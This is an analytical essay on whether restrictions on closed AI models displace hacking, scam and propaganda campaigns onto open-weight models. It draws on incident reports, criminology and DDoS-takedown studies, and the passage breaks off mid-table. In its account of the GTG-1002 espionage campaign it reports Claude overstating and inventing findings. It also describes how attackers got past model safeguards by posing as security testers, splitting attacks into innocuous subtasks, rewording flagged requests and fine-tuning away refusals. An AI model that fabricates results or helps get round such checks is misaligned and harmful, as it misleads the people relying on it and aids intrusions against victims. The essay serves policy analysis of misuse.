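# Whether controls on closed AI models push automated misuse onto open-weight models

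## Open-weight models, automated misuse campaigns and developers' safety frameworks

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn a user's input into output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed, which means they don't release the weights and customers send requests to servers that the developer or a licensed partner runs. Other developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run.

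The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their training data and code. For misuse, the important distinction is whether people can download the model. People often call any downloadable model "open source", though most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private.

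Open weights have plain advantages. A firm can keep sensitive data on its own machines, and researchers can study a model that they could never afford to train. The models are also good. The capability gap, meaning how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, was four to seven months for hacking when Britain's AI Security Institute measured it in the summer of 2026, as it reported in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

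### Which safeguards survive the download

As long as a model stays on its developer's servers, every request passes through the developer's systems, and most protection against misuse relies on that. Anthropic's (2026) online history of its safety policy describes a design from October 2024 with four layers. The first is access controls, which give ordinary customers the standard safeguards and allow adjusted ones only for partners Anthropic has vetted. The second is classifiers, models that recognise harmful content, which read each prompt and score the answer as the main model writes it. The third is slower monitoring, in which a cheap model might skim the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. The fourth is a rapid response to new jailbreaks, the tricks that get round a model's safeguards.

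The developer of a closed model can also ban a customer or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and it restored the earlier version after outside testers found the problem. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published later that year. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall the copies. Sites that host model files can delete them, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can keep running and sharing it.

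Other safeguards are built into the weights and stay with them when the model is downloaded. One is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down harmful requests. It is weak once the weights are released, because a user can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own examples) until it complies. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of open-weight text models that people have already altered to disable the safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, it did not need to fine-tune the model. The model occasionally refused, mostly on tasks that involved taking software apart to see how it works, and the testers tried again.

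Filtering the training data withstands fine-tuning better, since a model that was never trained on dangerous material has less for fine-tuning to bring out. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Several teams have used it to reduce what models know about biological risks, but Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. For hacking, then, nearly every safeguard against determined misuse of a capable model depends on someone controlling access to it.

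### An automated campaign: GTG-1002

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps with little supervision. In an automated misuse campaign, agents carry out most steps of a harmful operation (an intrusion, a fraud, a propaganda effort) while people mainly choose the targets and review the results. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first large-scale cyberattack of this kind. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and identified it as Chinese and state-sponsored. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, calls the group only "likely China nexus".

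The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

To get Claude to cooperate, the operators told it that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They had also built a program that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The hacking tools were mostly open-source software that security testers use every day. Anthropic divides the operation into six phases:

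| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered the targets and talked Claude into the work |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets at once and listed their services | Gave general direction |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Found weaknesses, wrote attack code and checked that it would work | Approved the move to a live attack |
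| Stealing credentials and moving through the network | Collected logins and certificates and tried them on internal systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved what to take out |
| Documentation | Kept running records of the whole attack | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

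In one sequence from the vulnerability phase, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic puts Claude's share of the tactical work over the whole campaign at 80 to 90 percent. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second. The figure is therefore an estimate of effort and a weaker guide to whose contribution mattered more, since people still made the decisions to escalate. Claude also hindered the group by overstating its findings and occasionally inventing them. It reported credentials that turned out not to work, for example, and the operators had to check its results.

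Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for hacking. It could do all this because the group's requests passed through its systems. But Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it could not tell from its own records whether the group carried on with another model.

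GTG-1002 was unusual for its time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of the users had used Claude to write malware, and only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a network. The study covered only accounts that Anthropic had caught and knew a good deal about, so the proportions may not hold for misuse in general. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, although it used about as wide a range of techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. It differed from them in having software that chained the techniques together.

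Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and anyone could download attack frameworks that did much of what GTG-1002's program had done. These frameworks remain available to an attacker who loses access to one model.

### Safety frameworks and usage policies

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which safeguards a model must have if it reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

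Under a safety framework, a developer names a capability threshold in advance and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, stronger safeguards apply. Several developers have also applied these safeguards as a precaution when their tests could not rule the capability out. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for the risks it tracks. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

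In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI judged for the first time that one of its models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding triggered stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was by then already rewriting its safety framework. The 2025 wording may therefore not last.

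A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. It applies regardless of how capable the model is, and the developer enforces it by monitoring use and closing accounts. Fraud, propaganda and ordinary hacking have usually come under these policies. An early version of Anthropic's policy banned scams, phishing, malware and unauthorised access to computers. Anthropic (2025) added a section on breaking into computers and networks because of the new abilities of agents. The section took effect on September 15, 2025, at about the time GTG-1002 came to light. In its guidance on agents, Anthropic also forbids customers to automate influence operations. Penalties range from slowing a customer's access to ending it, according to a clause reproduced by the archive ConductAtlas.

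In one propaganda case in its 2026 report, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write articles and to give real ones a political slant. The sites had published at least 8,913 pieces in about 20 languages but attracted few real readers. Anthropic removed the account under its usage policy, without having to show that Claude had crossed any capability threshold.

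Safety frameworks cover less than usage policies because they deal with the worst outcomes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the usage policy and to research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and now addresses it partly through usage restrictions and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that the company appeared to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk. Developers differ in which risks they include. Google's framework covers harmful manipulation, and most frameworks cover advanced hacking. The safeguards that a framework requires at a threshold often consist of closer monitoring and stricter access, which are also used to enforce usage policies.

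### Where a blocked user can go

Displacement occurs when a control on one model causes misuse to move to another. The displaced share is the fraction of blocked campaigns that continue on another model. If a developer blocks 100 campaigns and 30 of them resume elsewhere, the share is 30 percent. Some blocked users give up. Others return to the same model under a new name, like the propagandists Anthropic found rotating accounts and using foreign phone numbers. This is evasion rather than displacement, and the developer can still act against it.

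A user looking for an alternative to closed models can self-host, which means running open weights on hardware they own or rent. No model provider sees the prompts or can cut off the user's access.

Self-hosting an open-weight model takes equipment and some skill, so a user may prefer to access one through a third-party host. The model is the same one they could have downloaded, but the host handles the requests, and if it monitors them for misuse, it can close the account.

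Another developer's hosted service may also work for a misuse campaign if its controls are weaker. Bengio and colleagues observe that safeguards differ considerably between companies. A request that one service blocks may therefore get through on another.

Some users get into closed models through stolen or resold access, usually with API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the model's provider. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys, hiding the traffic among that of the keys' owners. Brokers also sell access, but buyers cannot be sure what they are getting. A group that Anthropic investigated advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details. When a blocked user returns to the same model with a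 stolen key, that is evasion and does not count towards the displaced share. It still matters to the argument, because a user who can buy renewed access to a closed model has less need of open weights.

Only self-hosting hides the campaign from every provider. With the other three, a company handles the requests and could in principle notice the campaign, though it may mistake the attacker for an ordinary customer. Thieves who copied a closed model's weights could also self-host that model, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025.

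Arguments about these alternatives often depend on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available models and tools. The term comes up mostly in debates about releasing weights, but it also applies to closed models, because a safeguard prevents little harm if the blocked user can do the same damage with another model or tool. How much this possibility weakens the case for safeguards, or for the capability thresholds that trigger them, depends on how many blocked campaigns continue elsewhere, especially on self-hosted weights, and how much harm they still do there.

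## The view that stricter controls on closed models mostly move misuse elsewhere

Some security specialists think blocked campaigns will mostly continue elsewhere, and two events in June 2026 prompted them to say so in print. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Four days later the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called probably the most powerful text-only open-weight model.

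Fable and Mythos share the same base. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that Anthropic trained Fable to refuse offensive hacking and put a classifier in front of it, while Mythos, which only vetted organisations could use, would write an attack on request. The US imposed the export ban on both models after tests in which Amazon's researchers got past Fable's classifier. The government lifted the ban on June 30, and Fortune (2026) reported Fable back in service the next day.

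The two fullest statements of the argument date from the weeks of the ban. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wrote as a former head of AI security work at Meta. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote for a weekly newsletter on cybersecurity policy. Their case rests on five premises:

1. A determined attacker who loses a closed model can switch to an open-weight one.
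2. Open-weight models are good enough for most campaigns.
3. Switching is cheap and getting cheaper.
4. Once attackers run their own copy, no developer can see or ban them.
5. Restrictions on closed models also keep the best tools from defenders.

### Whether an open model would do the job

Open-weight models are easy to obtain, and Saxe thinks fine-tuning GLM-5.2 to accept any request "should be trivial". Casper counted about 7,000 models already modified this way on the sharing site Hugging Face (*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, 2025). According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, governments could partly enforce controls on nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Copying a model file requires no comparable material, although the chips needed to run it are a closer equivalent.

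Attackers who can switch to open-weight models may still not do so. Saxe later told the policy podcast ChinaTalk that criminal gangs are businesses that take up technology at their own pace, and that a ransomware gang in Belarus won't necessarily adopt AI faster than Deloitte. Hackers were still using mostly closed models in August 2026, going by the chat logs described in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But Cisco Talos collected those logs from cloud-based tools, so they wouldn't include people who ran their own tools.

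Saxe's main point about quality is that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model users widely accepted as an agent that can keep working for a long time, about seven months after Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, had shown the same ability. Many users found it nearly as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at programming and command-line work, which is also the everyday work of hacking. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* reached a similar conclusion about its use as a general agent. These were programmers' impressions, and Stamos noted that when the weights came out, nobody had yet published tests of the model's hacking ability.

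Saxe also argues that most attackers don't need the best model. He divides their work into stealing from individuals through scams, stealing from organisations through ransomware, and pursuing the aims of states. In his view no single hard task limits most of this activity, so an agent that speeds up many ordinary tasks could change all of it. With little human supervision, a fine-tuned open model could keep up the long false romances that investment scammers use to win a victim's trust. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, was a big jump in turning flaws into working attacks, but this matters little to intruders, who mostly get into networks by deceiving people or exploiting known flaws.

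None of the hacking cases that Anthropic reported for December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos. Perhaps the attackers did not need the strongest models, or perhaps the extra safeguards on those models worked.

Uren argues that "straightforward, workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore." He cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model released in late January 2026. On structured security tasks, Kimi competed well with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were one to two months older, but it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

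Uren's main example is a hacker who used those two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. The research group OALABS obtained the hacker's working files. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, partly because he had asked Claude to edit his résumé. They could not confirm that he made any money. Uren thinks the hacker could now "easily" automate as much with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine.

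This is a conjecture, and the case supports it poorly. OALABS was struck by how little the hacker contributed. He gave vague instructions and Claude worked out the rest. A weaker model might have left gaps that he couldn't fill. Uren himself writes that open-weight models speed up the work of expert users and that they could not yet run a whole campaign unaided. The hacker also had little reason to switch. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one of his requests and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request, stressed that he had permission, and got his answer. Because he got past the closed models' safeguards, the case can't show where misuse goes when those safeguards hold.

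### The cost of switching and the loss of sight

For an ordinary programmer, moving from Claude to GLM-5.2 means changing a few settings. Alderson explains in *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)* that Z.ai and the hosting company Fireworks accept requests in the same format as Anthropic and OpenAI. The programmer gives Claude Code a new address, a key and the name of the model.

Running GLM-5.2 privately is harder because it has 753 billion parameters and fills 1.51 terabytes. Saxe estimates that it would take eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips "in a warehouse somewhere", and fewer once people release compressed versions. He told ChinaTalk that in 12 to 18 months a model that automates hacking fairly well might run on modest equipment.

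Switching to an open-weight model through Fireworks is easy, but it doesn't hide the attacker's activity, because the requests still go to a company's servers. A commenter on Saxe's essay suggested this as one reason more criminals had not adopted DeepSeek's V4 models.

Being watched is the heart of Saxe's argument. Attackers could already open fake accounts and talk closed models into helping them. But the developers kept logs, and anyone who came under suspicion later risked exposing their methods, aims and targets. Saxe calls this "the cost of hiding in a panopticon" and believes it was high enough to limit attackers' use of agents until GLM-5.2 arrived. That is a large concession, since it means that monitoring of closed models had been reducing misuse up to June 2026. (The hacker in Addis Ababa, with his résumé on the attack server, seems not to have felt the cost.)

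Saxe expects an illicit market to make the hidden switch easy as well. Criminals already buy much of what they use. Some groups write ransomware, others deploy it, and brokers sell access to networks they have broken into. Saxe forecasts that sellers will add hosted access to near-frontier open-weight models, so customers will need no chips of their own and face no usage policy. He also expects them to sell harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a job with many steps. Some harnesses are already free, such as PentAGI, one of the attack frameworks Anthropic described. Saxe's only support for the hosting forecast is the analogy with other criminal markets.

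Customers of such a business would still depend on a host who could read their prompts, and police could seize its servers. Uren's newsletter describes the results of Operation Endgame, an international police effort that has been taking down criminal services since 2024. Some returned quickly, with the SystemBC malware back within three months and DanaBot within six. When police disrupted several programs that steal passwords and other data, criminals moved to a rival, Rhadamanthys, until police took that down too in November 2025. Uren, who compares the work to mowing a lawn, still thinks the raids are worthwhile because criminals lose time rebuilding and come to distrust their suppliers.

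This is hard to reconcile with Uren's description of keeping dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle". If displacement doesn't make police raids pointless, it doesn't by itself make controls on AI models pointless either. But police can raid a criminal service again when it returns, whereas they may never find a privately held copy of a model, and this difference supports Uren's view.

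### What defenders lose

Two days into the June ban, more than 40 security specialists had signed an open letter against it, organised by Stamos. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that they argued the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. Stamos said the government had been alarmed by Fable's ability to write a proof of concept, a short program showing that a flaw can be exploited. The signatories replied that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. Stamos acknowledged that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws, which is also why defenders wanted it.

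Saxe goes further, arguing that a faster release of Mythos and of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the government had also held back, would have done more good than harm. His reason, he told ChinaTalk, is that defenders had fixed tens of thousands of flaws with AI's help while attackers made little use of its ability to find new ones. In his essay, he accepts that attackers will sometimes reach closed models too, if that is necessary to get the models to defenders.

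Others doubt that defenders are ahead. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. Saxe himself had argued in a March 2026 post, titled "Dual-use AI security tools advantage attackers", that attackers had the advantage because tools for finding flaws were ahead of tools for defence. He proposes getting the best models to the companies that build defensive products.

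How much defenders lose depends on the control. A government ban takes the model from everyone, whereas closing one attacker's account barely affects defenders. Classifiers fall somewhere in between. When ChinaTalk's staff used Claude to prepare the transcript of Saxe's interview, the service switched them from Fable down to Opus 4.8 because it had flagged the material as hacking-related. Vetted access helps the organisations that get it, but Saxe worries about places like regional hospitals with one or two IT staff, which are unlikely to be among the first to get access.

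Stamos also passes on the security engineer Niels Provos's worry that companies will keep an open-weight model as a backup if they can no longer count on American models. A ban could then enlarge the market for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released.

### The Five Eyes statement

Uren presents his column as a response to NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued on June 22. The agency heads concede that AI lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. They expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. They urge business leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, install fixes faster, replace unsupported systems, tighten logins, prepare for breaches and use AI in their own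 defence.

Uren reads this as an admission that no one can restrict AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users any longer. The agencies do not say this, and they do not mention open-weight models, guardrails or limits on who may use a model. Their advice would be sound whether controls stopped few attacks or most of them. They do lend some support to the premise about defenders, since they say defenders must adopt AI as attackers have.

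OpenAI came closer to Uren's position in August with *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which Anthropic also backed. The document warns that attacks will spread in the coming months as "models around the world" improve, and that there is limited time to strengthen defences.

### Achieving less, achieving nothing and backfiring

The premises can support a weak conclusion, that controls achieve less than their supporters claim, or a strong one, that they achieve nothing or do harm. A little arithmetic separates the two. Suppose a stricter control blocks campaigns that would have done an amount of harm H. Let d be the displaced share, and let r be the harm a displaced campaign does as a fraction of what it would have done on the closed model. The control then prevents

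H × (1 − d × r).

If 30 percent of campaigns move and do just as much damage, the control prevents 70 percent of the harm. If 90 percent move but do only 80 percent as much damage, it still prevents 28 percent. The weak conclusion needs only some displacement, but for controls to achieve nothing, the product of these two shares, d × r, has to reach 1. Almost every attacker would have to switch and still do almost as much damage.

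Controls can backfire in two ways. Stricter refusals might drive off attackers whom the developer would otherwise have watched, caught and reported to their victims, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Those attackers could do more harm after they move, which would push r above 1. Defenders might also lose more from the restriction than it prevents in harm, even if few attackers switch.

| Premise | For the weak conclusion | For the strong conclusion | How to test it |
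|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can switch | True of some | True of nearly all, if controls are to achieve nothing | Trace blocked campaigns to other models |
| Open models are good enough | For some campaigns | For nearly all, with little loss | Run the same attacks on open and closed models |
| Switching is cheap | Cheap enough for some | Cheap enough for nearly all | Price the hardware, skill and time |
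| Switched attackers vanish from view | Not needed | One way for controls to backfire | Find out how many self-host and how many use monitored hosts |
| Defenders lose the best tools | Not needed | Another way to backfire | Compare flaws fixed and attacks stopped with and without access |

Rescorla calls guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective", says that sophisticated users can turn to open ones, and recommends managing the damage at a later stage. Toner made a similar case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, before GLM-5.2 appeared. She argues that dangerous abilities will spread, so society should prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. On that view, a control that will eventually fail may still be useful for the months it lasts.

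Uren and Saxe write as if they held the strong conclusion, but their evidence mostly supports the weak one. Uren concedes that his hacking case doesn't necessarily show that safeguards are ineffective. Saxe defends access to Mythos partly because Anthropic's staff monitor it around the clock for misuse, which is an argument for monitoring. His argument that controls backfire is strongest against the June ban, which took away a monitored model while GLM-5.2 stayed available to anyone.

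All five premises are factual claims, but some are easier to test than others. Pricing chips or running an attack on a simulated network is easier than counting attackers who have successfully hidden. Uren's policy advice also depends on a forecast that everyone will one day have a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk, but he gives no date. Saxe, by contrast, expected attackers to have their own breakthrough in automation, like the one Claude Code brought programmers, before the end of 2026.

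## The view that controls reduce harm even when some misuse moves

Supporters of controls on closed models can agree with Saxe and Uren that some attackers will switch to open weights, and that developers won't see what they do there. Controls still reduce harm if those attackers do less damage with a worse model or start months later than they otherwise would have, or if enough attackers give up instead. The best evidence on whether attackers give up comes from criminologists, who have studied for decades what offenders do when someone blocks their usual crime.

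### What an attacker loses by switching

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap is based on tests, and Clark suspects in *Import AI 465* that test scores overstate how capable open-weight models are. Clark writes that these models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 seemed tuned to do well on benchmarks. This is an impression, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

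Small weaknesses add up over a long attack. If an intrusion takes ten consecutive steps and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, about 60 percent of its attempts succeed. At 90 percent per step, about 35 percent do. These figures are invented, but the effect is general. An attacker can make up some of the difference by trying again, and the open-weight models in AISI's tests cost much less per attempt.

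How much attackers lose by switching models also depends on their own tools and expertise. GTG-1002 had its own attack software and people who could check Claude's work, so a weaker model might have slowed the group without stopping it. The hacker in Addis Ababa, by contrast, relied on the models for nearly everything. Scams and propaganda require less capability from a model, and a propagandist may lose almost nothing by switching.

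### Time to prepare

AISI calls the capability gap "preparation time". Defenders who can use the strongest closed models have those months to act before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) had already described the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users as crucial for building society's defences.

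On this view, a control can do some good even if every attacker it blocks switches to an open-weight model, because open-weight models are several months behind closed ones in ability. Without controls, attackers could freely use the closed model from the day it comes out, and defenders would get no head start.

Toner uses the idea of an "adaptation buffer" to explain why the delay can't last. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls fast once a model has reached it. Within a couple of years, an ability that first needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She therefore rejects permanent restrictions as invasive and ineffective, but supports limited ones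 that delay wide availability. Better forecasting would also lengthen the buffer, since defenders could start work before a dangerous ability arrived. She warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very quickly.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put the delay at a few months at most. They conclude that governments should focus on resilience, for example by helping schools, hospitals and power companies find their own weaknesses. They also think a society that relies on restrictions alone will suffer more when the restrictions fail. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, but they object to treating the delay as the main defence.

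Project Glasswing offers some evidence on whether defenders use the time well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and repair them.

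*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large American technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. This suggests that the extra disclosures gave attackers no new openings. Much of the benefit of repairing the extra flaws would come later, once attackers had models that could have found them.

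VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much less encouraging. By November, Anthropic's list had grown to 37,966 findings, with just 217 marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes had been added since September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Both findings could be right. Large firms may repair their own code quickly while the maintainers of open-source projects struggle to check what Anthropic sends them, and the list may miss some repairs. But seven months is also the upper end of AISI's estimate of the gap. If open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview at that pace, many of the repairs will still be unfinished when they do. AISI cautions that they may not catch up that quickly, because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability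 it had seen.

### Offenders who give up

Situational crime prevention means making a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks or stricter identity checks. Critics have long objected that offenders will just go elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, containing 574 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks. In 27 percent, crime also fell in places, or against targets, that the project had not covered, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the project's gains with any crime that moved to other places, and the gains tended to be larger.

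The 26 percent is the proportion of checks in which evaluators saw signs of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. In any of those cases, a few crimes could have moved or most of them. The closest match to switching AI models is tactical displacement, in which offenders commit the same crime by another method. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that evaluators had looked for this only 49 times and found it 11 times. It also warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for confident conclusions.

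The centre's explanation of why people give up may apply to AI misuse better than its percentages do. Offenders tend to stick to places and methods they know, and many commit a crime only because it is easy. When Swedish banks and shops faced a wave of cheque fraud, new identification procedures greatly reduced it, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other likely crimes. After police closed down a street prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another opportunity, but even they commit fewer crimes while they learn a new method.

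A large experiment in Colombia suggests the opposite. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,919 streets in Bogotá, where the city increased policing and services in some places and not in others. Crime mostly moved to neighbouring streets, and property crime moved most easily. The likely range of results rules out a fall in total crime of more than 2 to 3 percent, although homicide and rape may have fallen by more. One explanation is that people with a lasting motive, such as money, commit their crimes elsewhere, while crimes of passion are prevented. If that is right, ransomware and espionage would probably move too, because they are highly calculated.

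### Police raids on DDoS-for-hire services

The nearest online parallel is the market for DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to young people with few technical skills. Police have repeatedly acted against the sellers, and researchers can estimate the effect on attacks partly with decoy servers that booters try to use. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) covers police actions up to 2018, and *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers two later waves of raids.

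| Action | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | About 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | About 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | About 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear effect | None |

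The sellers recovered even faster than the attacks did. Of the 48 booters that police targeted in December 2022, 25 came back, after a median of 19 hours. All 11 that police targeted the following May came back, after a median of 42 hours. But the other 23 booters from the first wave never returned, and the revived sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals.

Attacks recovered anyway, apparently because customers found new services or other methods. A fall of 20 to 40 percent for six weeks is roughly 2 to 5 percent of a year's attacks. Vu and colleagues note that this may overstate the effect, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post about the same research, says short disruptions are still valuable, especially in school holidays, when attacks are common. It says it would be a success if teenagers stopped using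 booters casually and only committed criminals still used them.

Payment records show that a less convenient way to pay can be enough to put customers off, even when attacks are still for sale. When PayPal became hard to use for buying attacks, a large booter called vDOS switched to Bitcoin. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, used vDOS's leaked database to show that customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch. Collier and colleagues cite a figure of 11 percent for the share of PayPal customers who did. Some of the others may have gone to a competitor, though, which the records of a single booter can't show.

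### Where the comparison with AI models fails

These studies are a reasonable guide to casual misusers, who may stop when a closed model refuses their requests or the provider closes their account, but a poorer guide to organised groups. Some features of open-weight models also make displacement easier than it was in any of these cases.

When police seize a booter, the operator has to replace its servers, web address and customers. Police can't seize open weights in the same way, because copies cost almost nothing and any number of attackers can hold one. The DDoS evidence would apply fairly well to the criminal hosting services that Saxe predicts, since they would have servers and customers to lose.

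Unfamiliarity is also less of a barrier for hackers than for burglars. A burglar who moves to another town has to learn its streets, but a hacker who points Claude Code at GLM-5.2 keeps the same program and most of the same habits. Open-weight models also keep improving, whereas the next street changes little from year to year. An attacker who gives up in spring may therefore find a good enough substitute by autumn.

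Displacement is also harder to detect with AI misuse. The researchers in Bogotá could look at crime on neighbouring streets, and decoy servers record DDoS attacks whichever booter sends them, but no comparable count exists of AI-run intrusions or scams across all models. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges that studies may miss offenders who move to places without data or to crimes that are hard to detect. A move to self-hosted models fits both descriptions, which is a reason to doubt low estimates of displacement.

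### When a new control backfires

Whether a new control helps depends partly on how many campaigns the provider was already stopping. Take a group of campaigns on a closed model, all of which the new control would block, and count the harm of one undisturbed campaign as 1. If monitoring and bans already stop a share p of them, the average harm per campaign before the control is 1 − p. Afterwards it is d × e, where d is the displaced share and e is the relative harm of a displaced campaign (the r of the earlier formula). The control backfires when

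d × e > 1 − p.

A control increases harm when the campaigns that resume elsewhere do more damage than the campaigns the provider used to miss. The values below are illustrative, not measured.

| Displaced share (d) | Relative harm (e) | Already stopped (p) | Harm before | Harm after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Helps |
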